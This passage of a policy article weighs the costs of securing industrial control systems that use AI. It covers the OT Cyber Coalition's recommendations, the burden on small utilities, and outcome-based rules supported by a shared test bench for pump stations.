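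Much of the disagreement disappears when the cost of each measure is considered separately. A fixed limit on a learned controller's adjustments, a spare sensor and a mechanical relief valve all come from the same reasoning as the advanced methods, and many plants already have them. Watermarking, moving target defence and adversarial training cost more and have weaker evidence. Most theorems also assume basic security. An operator whose devices still have default passwords has no protected channel, so a guarantee that relies on one does not apply. Most plants should therefore address passwords and segmentation first, but a plant where AI can already write to the controls needs limits on those commands immediately.

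Industry groups want governments to fund or require several of these measures. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration on baseline security, AI-based cyber defence and resilience during disruptions. These include stronger secure-by-design requirements, protection for old equipment that cannot be patched, and money for operators with few resources.

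In a letter to NIST, OT Cyber Coalition (2022) described itself as a group of leading cybersecurity vendors, founded by Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable. IEEE ComSoc's *U.S. cybersecurity firms seek tech standards to secure critical infrastructure* calls it a lobbying group. Requirements and public funding would create demand for what its members sell, so the recommendations on AI-based defence deserve the most scrutiny. The advice can still be good. Strand, who criticises the report, calls its contents "great advice" that operators needed 15 or 20 years ago.

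In an open letter, more than 100 technology, security and financial firms called for wider access to defensive AI. *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (IANS, 2026) reports the view of IANS's own advisers that operators also need trained staff and stronger fundamentals to use it.

### Uniform rules and small utilities

The argument for uniform rules is that one weak site can endanger others, as the wind farm in Poland did, and that customers cannot choose a safer water supplier as they might a safer car. Lee told the Japanese briefing that the United States had raised protection across its power sector by making security measures mandatory and letting utilities recover the cost through their rates. He sells products that help utilities comply, so his view is not independent, but his example shows how customers can fund such measures where rates can rise.

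Small utilities have less room to raise rates because they have fewer customers to share the cost. A $100,000 measure costs 10 cents per customer at a utility with a million customers and $50 per customer at one with 2,000. Small utilities are also short of staff. In the SANS survey of practitioners, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET, found that differences in resources strongly affect how well operators can manage AI risks, and recommended providing poorer operators with money, training data and staff.

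Plants also differ too much for a single list of controls. DFRLab's *OT Cyber Policy* (2024) argues that US policymakers do not fully understand these systems or how failures spread between them. Strand similarly criticizes standards written without knowledge of old equipment. Uniform rules can also fail in court. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Several states and water industry associations challenged the requirement, and the agency withdrew it in October.

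A regulator could require the same outcome from every operator and let each choose how to achieve it. In 2024, PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, recommended performance goals for infrastructure resilience. In control terms, every operator would name its safe set, its fallback and the time it can run without communication, and would test all three. A village water works might pass with a float valve, a pressure gauge and someone who knows how to run the pump by hand. A utility that lets a learned controller send commands to its pumps would also have to declare an attack bound and pass the tests in the table.

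This would put most of the cost on operators who choose the more complex technology, and a small utility could avoid that cost by using AI only for advice. But large utilities would then get most of the savings from learned control. Governments that want small utilities to share those savings could pay for a common test bench, where engineers falsify sensor readings and cut communication links on a copy of the standard equipment. They could use the bench to certify a filter and fallback for one type of pump station, and each utility would then need to check only that its own station matches the type.
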